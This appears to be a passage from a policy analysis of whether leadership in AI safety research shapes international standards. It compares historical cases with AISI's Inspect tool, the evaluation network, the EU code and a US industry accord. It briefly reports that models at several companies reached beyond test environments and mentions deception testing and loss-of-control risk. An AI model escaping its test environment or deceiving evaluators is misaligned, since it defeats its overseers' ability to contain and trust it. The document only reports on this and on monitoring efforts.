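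Elsewhere, both the United States and the countries it might have helped were more cautious. The United States declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, it gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear weapons, but not the locks themselves. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a secret switch to disable the weapons. Much the same fear led to the rejection of Simon and Speck. Pakistan says it has developed its own codes.

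Good relations between experts can begin when one side has much more to teach. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that China was a latecomer to nuclear science and safety and eager to learn, while the United States led in every area and was eager to resume collaboration. These relations can also outlast official ones. NTI (2026), an American nuclear security nonprofit, reports that competition between the two governments has derailed official engagement, ten years after they opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

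RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons for AI. Contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later, and American help with safety must not also advance China's AI capabilities. The paper suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as incident reporting. This seems too cautious for methods that researchers have already published, since China can use those anyway.

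The nuclear case differs from the game in that the two countries didn't need identical locks and so had nothing to fight over. Some AI safety methods are similar. A rival could read about a way of containing AI agents and write its own software, without trusting any foreign code. A shared test is harder to establish, because its value depends on both countries believing the same result.

### Ozone: when a company stood to gain

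In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. The chemical industry tried to discredit the theory, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), but the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1986, the year after scientists discovered the ozone hole, DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed an international limit. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

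In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas gives much of the credit to scientists and the officials who worked with them. He describes how they gathered evidence, passed it to governments and companies, and helped to write the policies. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on the study, shows that many of them worked at American institutions, including NASA, Harvard and the State Department. Haas thinks their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, because other governments and firms then had to respond to them.

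*There's money in the air*, by Maxwell and Briscoe, gives more weight to profit. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international limit offered DuPont and a few other producers a market for more expensive substitutes. DuPont had spent about $70 million researching these in the late 1970s. The Rapid Transition Alliance, an environmental network, adds that the American aerosol ban had spurred innovation, so DuPont could hope to export alternatives to Europe.

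These accounts mostly describe different steps in the same process. DuPont would have faced no threat of regulation without the science, and it would probably have kept fighting if there had been no plausible substitutes. The treaty then sped up the search for substitutes. In 1988 the industry wasn't expected to produce the main substitute for refrigerators on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont announced that it would start doing so by the end of 1990.

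The treaty also gave other countries reasons to join. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay to phase out the chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

Relying on companies had a drawback. Falkner describes how they rushed to expand production of HCFC-22, a substitute that did less damage to the ozone layer, although scientists were warning by 1988 that it might soon be unacceptable. American and European positions on such substitutes later diverged, partly because their companies had invested in different ones. An AI company with a head start in one safety method could similarly support an international standard that requires that method, even if a better one is being developed.

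### When a research lead mattered

The cases differed in the conditions that might turn a research lead into influence:

| Case | Could others check or rebuild it? | Did they trust the leader? | Cost of adopting | Market or legal lever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Yes | Mostly | Low, with no royalties | American government purchasing | Spread worldwide |
| Simon and Speck | Only in part | No | Low | Weak | ISO/IEC committee dropped them |
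| Early nuclear locks, Soviet Union | Yes, from the basic idea | No | Moderate | None | Built its own |
| Later nuclear locks, Pakistan | Not an American device | No | Unclear | None | Says it built its own |
| CFC limits | Yes | Mostly | Falling as substitutes improved | Trade restrictions | Every UN member joined |

Openness seems to have mattered most, because it reduced the need for trust. Cryptographers anywhere could attack the AES candidates, and foreign scientists could measure the ozone layer themselves. Even the Soviet Union could use the American idea for the lock, because it could build one without American parts. Potential adopters usually refused a device or cipher if they had to take the leader's word that it was safe.

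A market or legal lever helped AES and the CFC limits spread, but the Soviet case shows that one wasn't always necessary. Early timing mattered too. NIST started its quantum-resistant competition years before most organisations had to replace their encryption, and DuPont changed sides before the treaty's terms were fixed. These few, mostly famous cases can't show how much each condition contributes, and many other methods may have been open, cheap and early without becoming standards.

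Openness is also harder to achieve in AI safety than in encryption. A good cipher stays secure when everybody knows how it works, but a sabotage test can lose its value if developers train their models on its questions. A leading country could publish the method for generating and scoring the questions and let each country's testers keep their own secret set. Foreign governments could then check that the test works without having to trust the country that invented it.

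## Has leadership in safety research shaped AI standards so far?

Safety research has shaped how experts test AI systems, but has had less effect on what the law requires or which test results should stop a release. Britain has the strongest claim to influence beyond its economic weight, because other governments copied its safety institute and testers abroad use its software. But companies and a nonprofit invented the practice that has gone furthest towards becoming law, and the European Union and California had the power to require it.

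### A test for influence

Governments like to take credit for foreign policies that resemble their own, but two countries may have reached the same idea separately or copied it from a third. The claim that a research lead shaped a standard is convincing if it meets four conditions:

1. The leader's research came before the standard.
2. The adopter visibly used it, for example by citing it or running its code.
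3. At least one adopter was not already a close ally.
4. No simpler explanation, such as the size of the leader's market, accounts for the adoption.

Allies can choose a method on its merits, so a case that fails the third condition may still involve real influence from the research. That influence is harder to separate from the effect of the alliance.

### What Bletchley started

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release. The agreement was voluntary, but the AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that it had tested one model before release and that leading companies were engaging with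 its plans.

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up their own institutes in 2024, or gave the job to an existing body, and France and India followed in early 2025. The United States announced its institute in the same week as the summit, before the British institute had a record of success to copy. The other countries could have been copying Britain, and several used almost the same name. They also had a diplomatic reason to set up an institute, because it gave them something to bring to later meetings.

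Bletchley therefore helped to spread a norm that governments should be able to test powerful models themselves. The case that it persuaded companies to accept outside testing is weaker. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) appeared seven weeks before the summit and brought the number of companies that had promised such testing to 15. President Biden had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May. Britain added a public body with the staff to do the testing.

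Safety was still a main focus of the Seoul summit in May 2024, but it was less prominent at later summits. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its own a year later the AI Impact Summit. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration.

### How a company policy became a legal duty

The practice that has gone furthest is the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Its history is unusually easy to follow:

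| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, drawing on ideas from METR | Published the first framework |
| October 2023 | British government | Asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before Bletchley |
| May 2024 | 16 companies at Seoul | Promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others | Published frameworks |
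| July 2025 | Authors of the EU's code of practice | Made a framework the first safety commitment for companies that sign |
| September 2025 | California | Required large frontier developers to publish one |

Amazon and Microsoft cited the Seoul commitments in their frameworks, so there is little doubt that the commitments and the frameworks are linked. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, also signed the commitments, so they extend beyond Britain's allies.

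But METR and Anthropic led the original research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit together, got 13 more companies to promise what three had already done. This was useful diplomacy, and AISI's expertise may have made the request more credible, but a government with good advisers could have done the same by relying on others' research.

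### Inspect, a British tool in foreign hands

Inspect is a more plausible example of research leading to influence. AISI released it in May 2024 as free software for testing AI models. Testers use it to set tasks for a model, contain any code the model runs, score the results and keep a detailed log. The UK government's announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, presented it as a way to make safety testing more consistent around the world.

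Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive people, had already used its own software for tens of thousands of test runs. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. Moving its tests would take weeks, and Apollo would lose some control over the design. But Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests into the software its partners knew best, and it hoped a common format would make sharing easier. It was also impressed that AISI's developers often answered complex questions within hours. Finally, Apollo thought Inspect was the obvious candidate for everyone to settle on, and this reason becomes stronger as more people use it.

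According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main software. The American government also uses Inspect. NIST reports that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with Inspect's built-in agent. The British software therefore contributed to the evaluation in which CAISI estimated that American models lead Chinese ones by about eight months.

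CAISI also seems to have used British work for its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Arcadia Impact maintains a library of tests for Inspect, and in its funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, an AISI employee reports that CAISI based its version on the one in the library.

Market size can't explain any of this, because Britain never required anyone to use Inspect. The third condition is harder to meet, because the users who are easy to identify are British or American. UK AISI mentions other government users without naming them, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists Inspect but no use cases for it.

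Inspect's influence is also limited because it standardises only how people run tests. Its users still decide which dangers to test for, how often to test and what result counts as a pass.

A popular tool also needs maintenance, which seems to have been a low priority for AISI. Users had complained of crashes, and of tests that failed without anyone noticing. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff, but its AISI contract covered only 1.2. The contract was worth £53,000 for three months, less than 0.1% of AISI's budget for the year. Private donors provided the $50,000 needed to fill the gap. Paying for repairs would be one of the cheapest ways for AISI to encourage foreign governments to rely on its tools.

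### The network drops the word "safety"

In San Francisco in November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, and builds on a statement from the Seoul summit six months earlier.

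In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety". According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain also became the network's coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names, so the new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

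The network has since concentrated on how to run a sound test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Members had not agreed on whether a test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, which they would need to settle to create a shared test for sabotage.

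In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which is the clearest case of an institute's method entering an international text. CAISI had drafted a guide to automated tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until the end of March. According to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response by Princeton researchers, the draft divides the work into three stages:

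1. Define the objective and choose benchmarks.
2. Set up and run the tests.
3. Analyse and report the results.

The network's document covers many of the same topics as the American guide and builds on it, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) confirms. It gives outside evaluators more advice, including on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can so that a test doesn't underestimate its abilities.

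The US draft came first, and the network's document explicitly draws on it. However, the United States is a member of the network and helped write that document. Members had also discussed many of the same principles at a meeting in San Diego in December, so the network may have influenced the US draft too.

The document (NAAIMES, 2026, using the network's new abbreviation) also leaves out the hardest parts of safety testing: attacks on a model's safeguards, tests specific to AI agents, the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It refers readers to other sources, including METR's protocol, for more on agents. An evaluator could therefore follow every practice in the document and still not know whether an agent was safe to release. The network's members plan to work on agents next, which should show whether they can agree on more controversial questions as well as on good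 laboratory practice.

### A shared account of the evidence

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

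The report reviews evidence and doesn't recommend policies, so its influence would come mostly through the kind of expert network Haas describes, in which governments consult people who already share a view of the problem. One sign of this influence is that in 2025 the United Nations created a 40-member scientific panel on AI with a similar purpose. However, the UN's own advisers had proposed such a panel, and the older panel on climate change was an obvious model for both the report and the UN panel.

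The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The science is still just as useful, but the lack of US support is awkward for a document meant to give governments a common starting point. The US government is now the least committed to the document's conclusions, even though most of the companies whose models it discusses are American.

### What other countries took from America

The United States had influence through NIST before it had a safety institute. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, gives organisations a common process for identifying, measuring and managing risks. Singapore and Japan each worked with NIST to map their own guidance onto the framework, so that a company following one could see how far it had met the other. These mappings are visible uptake, but both countries are close partners of the United States, and their companies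 want to sell there. The mappings also leave each country's own guidance in place.

A government can evidently set a standard by acting first, even without a lead in safety research. In January 2025 President Trump revoked *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the order that President Biden had signed in 2023, but California's law on frontier AI and South Korea's 2026 rules use its threshold of 10^26 computing operations to identify the largest models. The threshold was a convenient cutoff above anything companies had then trained, and no safety experiment had shown that models become dangerous at that level.

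The White House document *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". If this is right, countries that buy American chips and models will also tend to accept American ways of checking them, whether or not the United States leads in safety research.

### A voluntary test with a secret threshold

The administration's testing policy fits poorly with any theory in which other countries copy what they can examine. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, directed officials to design a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to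 other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

The NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult about the framework, and the order doesn't name it among those they must consult about the threshold.

Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't classified, yet the public still couldn't read it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

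Secrecy is partly justified, because publishing hacking tests might give attackers ideas. But foreign governments can't adopt a threshold they haven't seen. An ally could still copy the general arrangement of early, voluntary access, which AISI had been using for about two years.

The order doesn't seem to have come from safety research either. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) traces the government's concern to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos are a simpler explanation for that concern than AISI's findings, though American officials may well have read those findings.

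Developers deciding whether to join the voluntary framework will know that the administration hasn't always relied on voluntary measures. It put export controls on Fable, a public model derived from Mythos, and told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. In the first, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure the models don't hack into systems or gain unintended access. The other three layers are an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee, which check whether those controls work.

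This structure closely resembles the one large companies use for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, external auditors and an audit committee. It could work well, but it clearly comes from financial regulation. The clearest contribution from safety research is that companies should monitor alignment as well as capabilities, although nobody can yet measure alignment reliably. Recent accidents probably influenced the clause about hacking more than safety research did. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

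The accord is not legally binding, though Trump described it as morally binding. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the president's new AI task force, may let the industry set up an organisation to regulate itself.

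The task force could still bring researchers into the process. Trump announced it on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). On 15 October it adopted its charter and asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk, including the control and accountability of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It has 120 days to finish its work, so its recommendations are due around mid-February 2027.

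No other government seems to have adopted the accord or the testing framework so far, but both are recent. The accord applies to companies that sell their models in most of the world, so foreign users may benefit from its controls anyway.

### Europe leads by law

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice explains how they can comply. Its safety chapter covers four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

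Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers must still comply with the AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that break it. American companies' most obvious reason to sign is to sell to Europeans without a legal dispute. On this evidence, the size of the European market did far more to persuade them than any European lead in safety research.

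Researchers nevertheless did much to decide what the code requires. The experts who led its drafting included Bengio; Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to found AISI; and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain had left the European Union and had no vote on the code, but people who had worked on its projects helped to write it. This is probably Britain's most important influence on binding rules, although it is hard to tell how much came from British research and how much from hiring people who would have been influential anyway.

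Europe's formal standards have progressed more slowly. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write detailed specifications for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft went out for public comment only that October. Most of this work concerns AI in products and in decisions such as hiring, so frontier developers still rely on the code. When the bodies write standards for frontier models, Britain can take part directly, because its national standards organisation kept its membership after Brexit. AISI has offered to help companies agree on good practice, which would be sensible preparation.

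### China writes its own tests

China has standards with pass marks, which the British and American efforts mostly lack. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published requirements for companies that offer generative AI to the public. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and human reviewers must find at least 90% of a sample of answers acceptable. The document later became the basis for a national standard.

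Foreign safety research has had little influence on these tests. Many of the questions concern political content that the Chinese government forbids, so few democracies would want to copy them. Companies comply because they can't legally offer a service otherwise.

There is more overlap on extreme risks. TC260's broader safety framework, revised in September 2025, includes the danger that people lose control of AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made safety commitments that resembled those from Seoul. Zhipu made both sets of commitments, so the idea could have spread through it, but the resemblance doesn't prove influence. Chinese institutions also formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. It has mainly represented China in international discussions and, unlike AISI, isn't known for testing unreleased models.

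If China was copying Britain, this is the best evidence that British ideas reached a rival. China took the parts useful in diplomacy, kept control of its own tests and stayed outside the network. In 2025 it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, so it would like to set some of the terms itself.

### Singapore brings the rivals together

Singapore has neither a frontier AI company nor a large market, but it has good relations with both the United States and China. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff of the leading American companies and professors from Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The Singapore Consensus emphasises research that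 competitors can share without giving any of them much of an advantage, just as aircraft manufacturers share safety information.

The Consensus builds openly on the *International AI Safety Report*, so it meets the first two conditions, and the Chinese participants help with the third. Britain's market is unlikely to explain this. But the Consensus is a list of priorities, which is several steps away from a standard. Researchers attended as individuals, and there is little sign that any government has changed its funding because of the list.

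Singapore may have more influence through its technical work. Its institute wrote the network's discussion paper on how to test a complete AI system instead of only the model inside it, a question members had left open in February. UK AISI reports that the Canadian and French institutes each took on another open question. Countries that write the first drafts are likely to strongly influence later guidance, even if they train no frontier models.

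### Two readings of the same record

Supporters of the British approach can argue that nobody would have listened to Britain without its research lead. Britain has a much smaller market than America or the European Union, yet it coordinates the network, provides the secretariat for the main scientific report and supplies software that American officials use. Canada joined the Alignment Project, helping to fund research that Britain manages. Supporters can also argue that it is unfair to look only at binding rules, because law usually comes last.

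Sceptics can reply that every important decision so far has depended on companies and other governments. Companies invented safety frameworks and decide who can test their models. In September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to interrupt AISI's access. European law gives developers a stronger reason to comply than any British research project can.

The cases give each side some support:

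| Case | Research came first? | Visible uptake? | Reached beyond close allies? | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Access to diplomatic meetings |
| Safety frameworks | Yes, at METR and Anthropic | Yes | Yes, Zhipu | Companies were already doing it |
| Inspect | Yes | Yes, in the software | Not known | None obvious |
| Network guidance | Yes | Yes | Perhaps Kenya | America helped to write it |
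| Singapore Consensus | Yes | Yes | Chinese researchers | Singapore's neutrality |
| American accord | Partly | Little | No | Accidents and corporate practice |
| EU code | Partly | Through its drafters | Yes, for anyone selling in Europe | Market size |

The sceptics are mostly right about obligations, while the supporters have the better case on methods. Obligations and methods may depend on each other, since the European code would be much vaguer if nobody had worked out how to test for dangerous abilities. But the same researchers might have done that work at METR, in a university or for the Commission, so it is hard to know how much would have been lost without a British institute.

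Two events in the near future could distinguish between the readings better than the record so far. First, the American task force or the companies' new standards body might cite the network's guidance or require tests like AISI's, which would be evidence of influence over a government that has little interest in foreign rules. Second, the network's members might agree on a test with a pass mark in their planned work on AI agents. If a developer then delays a release because its model fails, safety research will have shaped a standard in the full sense for the first time.
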